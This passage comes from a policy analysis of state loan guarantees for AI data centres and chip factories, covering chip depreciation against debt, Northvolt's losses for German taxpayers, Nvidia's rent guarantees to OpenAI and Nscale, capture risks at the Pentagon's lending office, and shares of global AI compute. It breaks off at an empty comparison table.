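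However, only an operator with a powered building and customers can earn that $15,000, and a guarantor selling chips after a default may have neither. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argues that owners rarely move racks once they are installed, so the value of a used chip depends on the price of the next rental contract at the same site. The credit agreements of CoreWeave and two of its competitors forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. There is little experience with renewals so far, because many of the large contracts signed in the AI boom have not yet reached that point.

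Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives a reason to expect lasting demand for older chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, complete a task at roughly a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model, and companies can run them on rented hardware. Ornn sells data on computing prices, so it gains from an active chip rental market, but the argument is plausible because many users care more about the price of an answer than about the age of the chip that produced it.

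A shortage of chips supports the price of old ones, but a shortage of power pushes it down. A site with a fixed power supply can run only so many chips, and newer chips do more work with the same electricity. An operator short of power may therefore scrap old chips that still run well to make room for new ones. A power shortage mostly supports the price of the site.

### When the debt falls more slowly than the value

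The table shows a £100 million loan that covers the full price of a set of chips and that the borrower repays in five equal yearly instalments. One column assumes the chips lose 35% of their value each year. The last column uses the rule CoreWeave's lenders accepted, under which the chips' value falls evenly to zero over six years.

| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips, losing 35% a year | Chips, six-year rule |
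|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £80m | £65m | £83m |
| 2 | £60m | £42m | £67m |
| 3 | £40m | £27m | £50m |
| 4 | £20m | £18m | £33m |
| 5 | £0 | £12m | £17m |

Under the six-year rule, the chips are always worth at least as much as the debt. If they lose 35% of their value a year, the debt exceeds their value for the first four years. The gap is widest after the second year, when the borrower still owes 60% and the chips are worth 42%. If the borrower defaulted then, an 80% guarantee would cost the state about £14 million. If a quick sale also brought the lenders only half the market price, it would cost about £31 million.

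A building loses value more slowly, but its loan lasts longer. A borrower who repays the principal of a 15-year loan evenly still owes two thirds of it after five years. With equal total payments, as in most home mortgages, the early payments are mostly interest, and at a 7% rate the borrower still owes 77% of the loan after five years.

Customers' contracts are often much shorter than the developer's loan. Anthropic has agreed to pay Nscale, a British AI cloud company, $45 billion for six years of computing in West Virginia, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. A developer that had a six-year contract and repaid the principal of a 15-year loan evenly would still owe 60% of it when the contract ended. CoreWeave's lease in Lanarkshire is long enough to avoid this gap, but CoreWeave may have to replace its own customers several times before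 the lease ends.

The guarantor's loss depends on when the tenant leaves and what the site is worth at that point. The table shows the state's loss on a £100 million building loan with an 80% guarantee, assuming the loan is repaid evenly.

| Sale price of the site | Default after year 5 | Default after year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| £80m (another operator wants it) | £0 | £0 |
| £50m (it needs new cooling) | £13m | £0 |
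| £20m (demand has collapsed) | £37m | £11m |

A tenant's departure in year five is therefore harmless to the guarantor in a strong market and expensive in a weak one.

### What strands a project

A fall in demand for AI compute is the most dangerous cause of failure because it reduces the value of every part of a project at once, and probably at several guaranteed sites together. The chips would lose the most value. A building with a large power connection might still attract ordinary cloud companies or a factory, though at a lower price.

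More efficient models are a less obvious threat. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need far less computing than its American rivals, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. But AI companies then bought more chips, probably because lower prices led people to use AI more. Efficiency can even make old chips more useful, since a smaller model runs well on chips too slow for a larger one. It would leave data centres underused only if the computing needed for each task fell faster than the number of tasks grew.

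Export controls could raise or lower recoveries. If the United States stopped selling chips to a country, the chips already there would become more valuable, while a new building waiting for its first chips might stay empty. Controls also limit who can buy used chips, so a lender in the Gulf could not simply sell them to the highest bidder.

If the power never arrives, the building is worth little more than its land. The chips may then be the better security, because a lender can resell uninstalled chips, but only if it acts quickly. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, a year's wait would cost about $10 billion per gigawatt if the chips lost 35% of their value in that time.

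A tenant's default costs a guarantor much less in a shortage, as in the Lanarkshire example, and there is a shortage now. Euronext's report on the Ohio campus for OpenAI describes land and power as growing obstacles to new data centres in the United States, where the grid is ageing and construction faces local opposition. Existing sites should benefit from these obstacles.

Lenders don't rely on the shortage alone. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes about $15.2 billion of loans for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres that the developer Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic. Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying rent. A separate debt of about $35 billion pays for the chips, and the chip designer Broadcom conditionally supports much of it. Google's promise would be worth little to lenders if they thought they could easily re-let the buildings.

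Nvidia is also cautious about the resale value of its own chips. It says it may support the resale value of up to 25% of some projects, after assessing each one, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026). Nvidia probably knows better than anyone else when its next chips will make the current ones obsolete, and it has a strong interest in convincing lenders that the current ones will last.

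### Northvolt and other failed plants

Northvolt, a Swedish company, was supposed to make Europe less dependent on Asian batteries. It sought bankruptcy protection in the United States in November 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. Its factories are a useful comparison for a chip factory because battery production, like chip production, is slow and difficult to scale up. Taxpayers were exposed to Northvolt in at least three ways.

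| Support | Size | Who bore the risk |
|---|---|---|
| German bond for a factory at Heide, 2023 | €600m | The federal government and the state of Schleswig-Holstein, half each |
| German guarantee on bank loans for a Swedish factory, 2020 | 80% of $525m | The federal government, with the banks bearing the rest |
| EU guarantee on loans from the EIB | €298m outstanding in November 2024 | The EU budget |

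For the project in Heide, northern Germany, the state development bank KfW bought a convertible bond, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. The federal government had promised to cover any loss and all of KfW's costs. After the November filing, the government said it would repay KfW, according to Bloomberg's *Germany Takes On €600 Million in Northvolt Debt After Insolvency* (2024). Silicon UK's *Germany Shoulders €600 Million Of Northvolt Debt* puts the total at €620 million.

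The government had considered the risk acceptable on the advice of the accountants PwC. As it told parliament in the Bundestag's *Northvolt-Wandelanleihe* (2026), PwC simulated the company's future value 20,000 times, and Northvolt failed to repay in full in only 14% of cases. PwC used a group of listed companies to estimate how much that value might vary, and it started from Northvolt's own plan, under which the company would become one of the world's ten largest suppliers within three or four years. PwC also found that Northvolt could not repay the bond by 2028 from its own business and would have to borrow again, much as Rapidus will while it builds its next generation of chips.

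One failure can't prove that 14% was too low. But according to press reports quoted by members of parliament, Germany's federal auditors found that officials had acted largely on "the principle of hope". The finance ministry did not make its own assessment. The government replies that more than 30 private investors invested on identical terms, and blames events it says it could not have foreseen, such as a crisis at one of Northvolt's main customers in 2024. It has since promised that more than one set of officials will check such decisions.

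Germany is getting a good part of the Heide money back, mainly because Northvolt had not spent it. The law firm Noerr (2026), which advises the project company, said in April that €153 million had gone back to KfW and that another €69 million would follow by the summer, for a total of €222 million, or 37% of the bond. The factory site is worth much less than it cost. dpa-AFX's *Lyten übernimmt Northvolt-Gelände wohl für 60 Millionen Euro* (2026) reported in June that the American battery company Lyten would pay about €60 million for it, or about 16% of the €378 million that Northvolt did not return. ntv's *SPD fordert mehr Einsatz für Lyten-Pläne* (2026) reported in October that the contract was still late. If the state received the full price, it would recover 47% of the bond in total.

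The 2020 guarantee is more like the Lanarkshire one, since it covered 80% of loans from commercial banks. According to iXPOS's *Bundeswirtschaftsministerium unterstützt Finanzierung*, it came from a foreign-trade programme for projects abroad in which Germany has a special interest, in this case supplying its car makers. In December 2024 an official told a parliamentary committee that the government still had $376 million at risk plus financing costs, according to osna.fm's *Northvolt Crisis*. The ministry later declined to update the figure.

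The government nevertheless told parliament in 2025 that it had given Northvolt no federal *Bürgschaften* (guarantees). This was true of its domestic programme, but a reader could easily conclude that there had been no credit guarantee at all.

Lenders to Northvolt's Swedish factories are probably recovering little. Northvolt had about SEK 80 billion ($8.3 billion) of debt. Lyten bought the factories (Energy-Storage.news, *'A win for Transatlantic relations' but a 'big loss' for creditors*), and Vimal (2026) gives the Swedish plants in that sale a book value of about $5 billion, but book value reflects what Northvolt spent and is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay. Staunstrup's *Så lite får Northvolts fordringsägare tillbaka* (July 2026) reported that many suppliers could expect only a small part of what Northvolt owed them. A bankruptcy trustee also put up for auction unused machines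 that originally cost about €300 million (DLA Piper, *Equipment worth 300 million EUR to find new owners*). The EU was exposed too, and Brussels Signal's *EU taxpayers set to lose more than €300 million* (2024) reported the expected loss.

Germany's ordinary guarantees have done much better. The Bundestag's *Bürgschaften des Bundes für Unternehmen* (2025) lists 18 large federal guarantees with €1.6 billion at risk. Since 2020 the federal government has paid about €150 million after companies including a shipbuilder, a department-store group and two car-parts makers failed. Fees have roughly covered such payments. These companies already had products and customers when the guarantees began, whereas lenders to a new factory have to rely on a plan, as they did with Northvolt.

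Two chip projects that failed in 2025 cost their governments less. Intel cancelled a factory in Magdeburg before Germany had paid any of the roughly €10 billion it had promised. Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon-carbide chips, went bankrupt before the US government had paid any of a proposed $750 million grant. Wolfspeed's plants kept running, and many of its creditors accepted shares in place of their debts, so a state that had guaranteed those debts could have ended up owning part of the company.

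### Terms that limit the loss

The simplest protection is to make the loan shorter than the useful life of what it pays for. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) recommends long debt for the building and much faster repayment for the chips, which lenders already practise to some extent. If the borrower repaid the £100 million chip loan over three years, the chips would be worth less than the debt only at the end of the first year, and only by about £2 million. But yearly repayments would rise from £20 million to £33 million, making an early default more likely. The lenders could instead keep the five-year term and lend less. If chips lose 35% of their value each year, a five-year loan stays covered by that value as long as it starts at no more than about 69% of their price.

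A state can also guarantee only the building and power connection, as the UK seems to have done in Lanarkshire. This leaves private lenders to finance the chips, which age fastest, and gives them a strong reason to study the chip market. It works less well in a country where nobody will lend against the chips, because the guaranteed building would stay empty.

If a government's guarantee does cover chips, the government could ask the manufacturer to bear the first part of any fall in their resale value, or ask a large supplier to guarantee the tenant's rent, as Google has done for Fluidstack. The state would then pay only for losses beyond what the supplier had covered.

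The order in which creditors are repaid also matters. Under Germany's domestic programme, banks must bear at least 20% of the risk and can't take extra security for that part or get it repaid first. Without such a rule, a bank could recover its own 20% from the best assets and leave the rest of the loss to the state. In 2011, the US Energy Department let $75 million of new private loans to Solyndra rank ahead of its own, a few months before the company failed.

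Northvolt's bond required the parent company to pass all the money to its German subsidiary as equity. Because the subsidiary stayed solvent, the unspent part was not lost in the parent's bankruptcy. A guarantor could similarly require a data-centre developer to hold each site in a separate company.

Step-in rights let the guarantor or lenders take over a failing borrower's contracts before the other parties cancel them. For a data centre, the important contracts are the power connection, the customer's lease and any software or maintenance agreements the site needs to keep running. The chips need the building's power and the building needs a tenant with chips, so the guarantor also needs an agreement with whoever financed the chips. Under such an agreement, the chip lenders might pay the rent for a few months while both sides looked for a new operator.

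These rights are only useful to someone who can run the site. A public fund probably couldn't, so it would need to choose a standby operator when it signed the guarantee and pay that operator a small yearly fee to be ready.

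## Which projects get backing, and who influences the choice

Good contract terms can limit the loss from a failed project, but they can't make up for choosing the wrong project. The main test is whether the project would have gone ahead without a guarantee. If so, the state takes on risk and gets no extra compute. The ten £200 million guarantees in the treasury example had a combined expected loss of about £77 million, or £7.7 million per data centre. If only two of the ten depended on the guarantee, the expected loss would be £38.5 million for each data centre the state added.

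Nobody can observe what would have happened without the guarantee, so officials have to rely on economic theory, studies of other schemes and the behaviour of private companies that guarantee similar projects with their own money.

### Sound borrowers refused, weak borrowers funded

The usual theoretical case for guarantees starts from *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981), in which Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss modelled a bank that can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones. Suppose the bank lends £100 million to each firm, and half the firms are safe and half risky. A safe firm's project always brings in £120 million. A risky firm's project brings in £150 million four times out of five and otherwise nothing, so it also averages £120 million.

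At 20% interest both kinds of firm borrow, and the bank gets back £108 million per loan on average. At 25% the safe firms drop out, because they would owe more than they earn, and the bank gets back only £100 million per loan from the risky firms that remain. It would have to charge more than 35% to do better than at 20%. The bank may therefore keep its rate low and turn some applicants away, even though every project is worth more than it costs. A guarantee would make it willing to lend to more applicants.

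David de Meza and David Webb reached the opposite conclusion in *Too Much Investment* (1987) by changing one assumption. In their model, successful projects all earn the same, and firms differ in how likely they are to succeed. Because the bank charges every firm the same rate, strong firms subsidise weak ones, and some projects get loans even though they lose money on average.

A guarantee can encourage weaker firms to apply. Suppose a project costs £110 million, with £10 million from the owner and the rest from a bank loan. It brings in £150 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Strong firms succeed 90% of the time and weak ones 25%. If only strong firms apply, the bank breaks even by asking for about £111 million back. A weak firm's owner would then receive about £9.7 million on average, less than the £10 million at stake, and so doesn't apply. Now suppose the state guarantees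 80% of the repayment for free. The bank can break even on an equal mix of strong and weak firms by asking for about £109 million. The weak firm's owner would now receive about £10.2 million on average and so applies, although the project costs £110 million and brings in only £37.5 million on average.

Data centres with long leases look more like de Meza and Webb's firms. The lease fixes the rent, so successful sites earn much the same, and projects differ mainly in how likely the tenant is to keep paying. But both theories assume that the bank knows less than the borrower. On a loan of £250 million, a bank can afford lawyers and engineers to read the lease and inspect the site, so it can learn most of what the borrower knows. With Rapidus, neither the banks nor the company knows what yield the factory will reach. The case for guaranteeing its loans has to rest on benefits to Japan that Rapidus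 can't charge its customers for, such as a safer supply of chips.

In *Loan Guarantees and Credit Supply* (2021), Natalie Bachas, Olivia Kim and Constantine Yannelis studied small-business loans that the US government partly guarantees. The guaranteed share falls from 85% to 75% once a loan exceeds $150,000, and banks made unusually many loans just under that limit. From the size of this cluster, the researchers estimated that one extra percentage point of cover increases lending by about $19,000 per loan.

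That is a large effect, about 13% of a $150,000 loan, but it can't simply be scaled up. If every percentage point of guarantee added 13%, an 80% guarantee would make a loan more than eleven times as large. A small firm can also borrow a little more or less, whereas a data centre is useless unless it raises enough money to open. And the study measures lending, not additional investment, since a firm whose bank keeps the loan at $150,000 may find the rest elsewhere.

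### What Nvidia's guarantees show about need

If private companies guarantee data centres, lenders evidently want somebody's credit behind them. It also means that the somebody need not be a government.

Nvidia is guaranteeing defined parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments for a campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. According to Nvidia's quarterly report (2026), the guarantee is limited to $105 billion across nine data centres with a combined 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia's exposure grows as each data centre opens and shrinks as OpenAI pays.

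According to the trade newsletter State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026), if OpenAI goes bankrupt or stops paying, Nvidia pays the difference between a minimum value set in the contract and whatever the site earns from a new tenant or buyer. If the minimum for one data centre were $10 billion and a new lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia, but that promise only matters once OpenAI can't pay its bills. DataVita's duty to reimburse the National Wealth Fund has the same weakness.

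The Texas guarantee is simpler. To install chips for Microsoft, the AI cloud company Nscale is renting a 234-megawatt site from the bitcoin miner Ionic Digital for ten and a half years, at a total of about $1.95 billion. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* reports that Nvidia guaranteed up to $860.3 million of the rent over the first five years. If the rent is the same every year, that is about 93% of what Nscale owes in that period. Nscale's parent company guarantees the rest of the lease. Neither of Nvidia's promises is strictly a credit guarantee, because Nvidia would pay a landlord instead of a bank, but a bank lending to the landlord benefits in much the same way.

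Nvidia says that AI cloud companies and model developers have plenty of demand but lack the credit ratings to sign long contracts for sites. It expects large cloud companies and other businesses with good ratings to secure sites without help. Nvidia gains from making the shortage of finance sound serious, but there is other evidence for it. Dina (2026), in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’*, reported on 31 October that Nscale had a $45 billion contract with Anthropic for its West Virginia site but had still not secured the money to build or equip the first building. Anthropic can leave if the financing misses a deadline. Nvidia was discussing a guarantee for that site too, but the companies had not signed one.

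The case for a state guarantee depends on the tenant. A data centre let to Microsoft or Google probably doesn't need one. CoreWeave, the tenant in Lanarkshire, is closer to the group that Nvidia describes. But an unrated tenant may be able to get a guarantee from its chip supplier, so a state should ask whether the supplier has refused before offering its own.

### Why a supplier guarantees, and what is left for the state

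Nvidia's data-centre and computing division kept about 71% of its sales as operating income in the quarter to July 2026. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, estimated that each generation of chips at the Ohio site would bring in $150–200 billion. At that margin, the first generation alone would earn Nvidia $107–142 billion in operating income, more than it could ever owe on the guarantee.

Nvidia can profit from guaranteeing a project on which a state fund might lose money. Suppose a $100 million guarantee enables $100 million of chip sales, and a default would cost the guarantor $60 million. Nvidia makes $71 million on the chips, so it comes out ahead even if default is certain, provided it gets paid for the chips and would not otherwise have sold them. A state fund charging 1% a year for five years collects $5 million, so it loses money on average if the chance of default is above about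 8%. The state also gets jobs, tax revenue and local compute, but these are harder to value.

The calculation makes Nvidia's deal look better than it is. Nvidia says it can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it could probably sell many of the same ones to other buyers. But the exclusive supply deal that Nvidia (2026) announced with the guarantee has some value, because it largely keeps rival chip makers out of one of the world's biggest sites.

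A supplier leaves several gaps for a state to fill:

- Nvidia has no reason to back a site that uses a competitor's chips.
- It says it will concentrate on "exceptional sites", so it may ignore a modest data centre for universities and small companies.
- Its Ohio guarantee doesn't cover the full cost of the site. The campus is partly on federal land, and American officials say that Japan will pay for its gas-fired power plants under a trade agreement, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*. The parties had still not signed the government funding agreement for the plants by 5 December, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*.

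The largest gap is cover against a slump in the whole industry. If OpenAI failed because demand had collapsed, Nvidia would have to pay out just as its own sales were falling and new tenants were scarce. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. A government's ability to pay depends much less on AI, so it could sell lenders protection that Nvidia can't, but it would be taking on the most dangerous part of the risk, as described in the previous sections.

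Nvidia's shareholders also influenced the size of its promise. Fortune (2026) reports that three days before Nvidia signed for $105 billion, it had already cut its original plan to less than $120 billion. State of AI attributes the reduction to investors' concerns about the risk. Few public guarantees face pressure from investors who have studied the risk and can sell their shares if they dislike it.

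### Why capture is likely

Economists call it capture when the firms that gain from a public programme steer it. A guarantee is worth a lot to a borrower because it can lower the interest rate. Cape Fear Advisors reports that lenders charged 7% on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, and between 12.3% and 16.9% on loans to the developer Fermi secured only on turbines and equipment. If a guarantee cut the rate on a $1 billion loan from 12.3% to 7%, the borrower would save $53 million a year before fees and could spend some of that on lobbying.

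Taxpayers have much less reason to pay attention. When a loss is only £20 each, as in the Arrow and Lind example, hardly anyone will spend time checking whether the guarantee was a good idea. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot to gain organise more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little.

Applicants can also help write the rules. A committee under NaBFID, the Indian state bank, proposed the guarantee fund that would protect NaBFID's own loans. The motive was reasonable, because officials who design a guarantee without asking lenders may produce one that no lender can use. The EU also sought expressions of interest from potential bidders before it wrote the gigafactory tender. But lenders and builders will naturally recommend broad cover, low fees and few conditions, and nobody in these discussions has the job of arguing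 for a smaller programme.

Banks also influence the choice, because a state that guarantees part of a loan usually relies on the bank to reject bad projects. Suppose a bank would lose 40% of a £250 million loan in a default, and an extra technical study costing £500,000 would reduce the chance of default by one percentage point. Without a guarantee, the study would save the bank £1 million on average, so the bank would have reason to pay for it. With 80% proportional cover, the study would save the bank only £200,000, so the bank won't pay for it. The state would save the other £800,000, so it should commission the study itself or require the bank to do so as a condition of cover.

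Some firms may become so prominent that the government feels it has to rescue them. A state that has guaranteed several buildings leased to one company would have the same reason to bail it out as Japan would have to rescue Rapidus. Companies and their lenders can foresee this, which gives them a reason to seek state involvement early, even on a small scale.

### OpenAI's letter to the White House

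On 27 October 2025 Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to the White House's science and technology office with a list of requests. Three of them bear on who pays for AI infrastructure:

- a wider tax credit for chip factories, so that it would also cover AI data centres, AI servers and electrical grid equipment;
- grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers of materials and components;
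- more use of existing federal loan programmes to build power lines.

The guarantees were for OpenAI's suppliers. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists producers of copper, aluminium, electrical steel and rare earths among the companies OpenAI wanted the government to help.

In early November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government might backstop financing for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark. Chief executive Sam Altman said help for a domestic supply chain was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", PYMNTS reports. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout for AI.

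Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and wrote to OpenAI that it seemed to be laying the groundwork for government guarantees. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee went further, and stated that OpenAI had asked for guarantees or grants that could prop up its data centres.

Altman is right about what the letter said on loan guarantees, and the Banking Committee's version overstates it. But the denial left out the tax credit, which Lehane did request for data centres and which would probably be worth much more. Congress had raised the credit that year to 35% of the cost of a chip factory, and OpenAI was planning more than $400 billion of investment over three years. If all of that had qualified, the credit would have come to about $140 billion, shared among OpenAI and the partners that own the sites. Guaranteeing the whole $400 billion would have cost taxpayers about $32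 billion on average, at the 8% rate the Commerce Department assumed for its chip loans. The public argument was about the smaller subsidy, probably because the word "guarantee" reminds people of bank bailouts.

Sacks also argued that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place. That would be true if the company failed through its own mistakes, but less so if a slump hit several companies at once. Nvidia, SoftBank and their lenders would all lose money if OpenAI failed. Lenders who remember Dubai World may doubt Sacks's statement.

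### The Pentagon's lending office and Fluidstack

The Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies the Pentagon considers important for national security, has become one of the largest sources of public credit in the United States. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding* reports that its lending authority grew from $984 million to over $210 billion, and that it now focuses on loans of $1 billion to $5 billion. At that size, 42 to 210 loans would use up the whole amount.

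On 10 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the office was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, an AI cloud company that develops data centres for Anthropic. The money would strengthen the American supply chain for data centres and the manufacture of some components, rather than build a new data centre, according to 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026) and RYT9's *เพนตากอนเจรจาปล่อยกู้สตาร์ตอัปคลาวด์ AI Fluidstack 5 พันล้านดอลล์*. It would be a direct loan, so no bank would share the risk. By early December neither side appeared to have announced a signed loan or an end to the talks.

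Fluidstack already has plenty of private money. It had recently raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion, and Google backs $1.3 billion of its lease obligations at one Texas site, according to BriefGlance's *TeraWulf Lands Google-Backed Financing for Texas AI Data Center*. A loan for its data centres would therefore be hard to justify. Component factories are a better candidate, because they take years to pay back and a cloud company's investors may not want to own them. But an established maker of transformers or cooling equipment might build and run the factories better, and the Pentagon can't easily find out whether that is true without holding a competition.

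How the office has chosen other borrowers is a reason for concern. ProPublica investigated a $620 million loan, announced in 2025, to Vulcan Elements, a rare-earth magnet maker with fewer than 50 employees. A venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner had bought a stake about three months earlier. Defence officials told ProPublica that the request came from Peter Navarro, a White House adviser and friend of Trump Jr., and that staff finished in weeks a process that usually takes many months. Estimates of Vulcan's value rose from about $200 million to $2 billion.

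The Pentagon says political connections play no role in its funding decisions. A spokesperson for Trump Jr. says Trump Jr. did not discuss Vulcan with Navarro, and the venture firm says it played no part in the loan. But people who have worked with the office told ProPublica that its new leaders rely more on personal networks than on applications. One mining company hired a lobbyist who knew someone linked to the office. Faturechi and Davis (2026) report in *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan* that Hadrian, a defence manufacturer in which Trump Jr.'s firm has also invested, may receive three times as much as Fluidstack was discussing.

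Published accounts of the Fluidstack talks mention no intervention of this kind. But when an office chooses borrowers privately, even a sound loan is hard to defend, because outsiders cannot compare the chosen borrower with the companies that never got a meeting.

### Ways to make the choice harder to steer

An open call lets officials compare projects and gives losing applicants a reason to complain about favouritism. It is also slow. One of the Pentagon office's programmes, for investment funds, chose 23 firms from more than 386 applicants. Fortune (2026) reports that one winner spent about ten months and more than $100,000 in legal fees on the process. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of what delay costs an American data centre implies that ten months would reduce the project's value by about 4.6%. The legal fees would be hardest on small companies.

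Officials in the Trump administration prefer to seek out borrowers instead of waiting for applications. This approach has some merit, because the firms keenest to apply for a guarantee may be the weak ones in de Meza and Webb's model. A compromise would be to let officials approach companies but publish each proposed deal for, say, 30 days before signing, so that a rival could offer to build the same thing with less support. The US Army is letting companies build data centres on its land. It chose them competitively and made them responsible for all the financing, which suggests that a state with land or power to offer may not need to offer credit at all.

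Published terms matter most when the state does not hold a competition. Warren asked the defence secretary what criteria the lending office uses and whether other companies had competed for the Vulcan loan. A published rulebook would have answered these questions in advance. American securities law required Nvidia to disclose, on the day it announced the Ohio deal, the limit on its guarantee, the events that trigger payment and the conditions that end it. The National Wealth Fund has disclosed much less about Lanarkshire. Governments could meet the same disclosure standard they set for listed companies.

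Making private lenders keep part of the risk is the best protection against careless lending by banks, but it doesn't prove that a project needed help. Matching private investment doesn't prove it either. Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan With LeoLabs* (2026) reports that in November the Pentagon office agreed to a conditional loan of $150 million to the radar company LeoLabs, which private investors matched dollar for dollar. The match could reflect investors' confidence in the project, but it could equally reflect their confidence in the government's loan, as Vulcan's tenfold rise in value suggests.

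Asking a company for a share of its profits is a better test of whether it needs a guarantee. The usual method is a warrant, which gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. A company that can borrow elsewhere on reasonable terms will probably refuse to hand over warrants, while one that needs the guarantee will accept. Nvidia took warrants in return for its earlier rent guarantees. But asking for warrants may also drive away strong companies and leave the state with desperate ones.

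The US government was to receive a $50 million stake in Vulcan. That would be 2.5% of the company at its $2 billion valuation after the loan became known, but roughly 25% at the earlier valuation of about $200 million. The loan created much of the difference, so the government should fix the share price before it announces anything.

Public guarantors could also copy a term in Nvidia's Ohio contract, under which the guarantee ends once OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. A state could similarly require a borrower to refinance a guaranteed loan without the guarantee as soon as banks would offer reasonable terms. Lenders would accept this more readily than a right to cancel the guarantee, because they would be repaid when it ended. Refinancing would also free the state's capacity to back another project, but the state would still be guaranteeing the borrowers that never became strong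 enough to borrow without its help.

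## Effects on who controls the world's AI compute

Governments back these projects partly because they want more say over AI compute, most of which is in one country and belongs to a few companies. Public finance can change where the compute is located, who owns it or who supplies the chips, but so far it has mainly affected location.

### Where the compute is, who owns it and who supplies it

Epoch AI's estimates cover all three levels of control that Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish.

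| Level | Latest estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Country | US 72%, China about 10%, everyone else 18% (compute acquired from 2022 to June 2026) | Customs records, plus estimates of Chinese production |
| Owner | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 71% together (end of 2025) | Chip makers' revenue, divided among buyers using analysts' estimates |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia 66%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% (shipments in the last quarter of 2025) | Mostly revenue divided by estimated prices |

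The national figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the 18% for the rest of the world comes from Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show roughly where the chips go next. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average.

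Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Customs records may show some of those chips arriving in another country, such as Malaysia.

An older method counts large clusters of chips one by one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used it to estimate that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in such clusters in March 2025 and China about 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds, because little is known about China's sites. Epoch AI now follows more than 60 very large sites that are running or under construction. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), they had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute,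 and only three of the top 60 were in China. Customs records are probably the better guide to national shares, because nearly three quarters of the world's compute is outside these sites.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five companies' combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's estimates start from statements such as Nvidia's disclosure that four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.

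Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner rather than user, so it credits rented chips to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading American AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 31% of the 20 million that chip makers had sold by then.

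The supplier figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* may already overstate Nvidia's lead, because shipments of Google's own chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But Google's growth would only move sales from one American company to another. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so a country that wants to avoid American chips has few alternatives.

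Hawkins and colleagues counted clusters of data centres instead of chips. Their survey covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three Chinese companies and three European ones, which have about 70% of the world market between them. About 40% of the 225 clusters had no AI chips, and 24 of the 33 countries with AI chips had chips suitable for training models. A cluster with a few thousand chips counts the same as one with 100,000, so the survey shows how widely AI chips are spread but not how much compute each country has. It also leaves out CoreWeave, Humain and India's Yotta, so it would miss most of the capacity that governments are now supporting.

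### How much public programmes could spread it

Supporters of public finance argue that it spreads compute to countries that private investors would otherwise neglect. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank paper, provides some economic support for this. It models trade in computing services among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because hardware has a world price and makes up most of the cost. Small differences in access to finance, regulation or buyers' trust could therefore cancel out the advantage of cheap electricity. A credit guarantee can improve access to finance, but it can't make foreign customers trust a country's courts or data laws.

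The table compares public programmes with some of the largest private projects. It converts the EU's planned 600,000 H100-equivalents into megawatts using OpenAI's end-of-2025 ratio of about 920 per megawatt. Newer chips would need less power. The Lanarkshire figure assumes CoreWeave installs about £600 million of hardware, and the Gulf figures exclude long-term targets.

| Project | Size | Position in December 2026 |
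|---|---|---|
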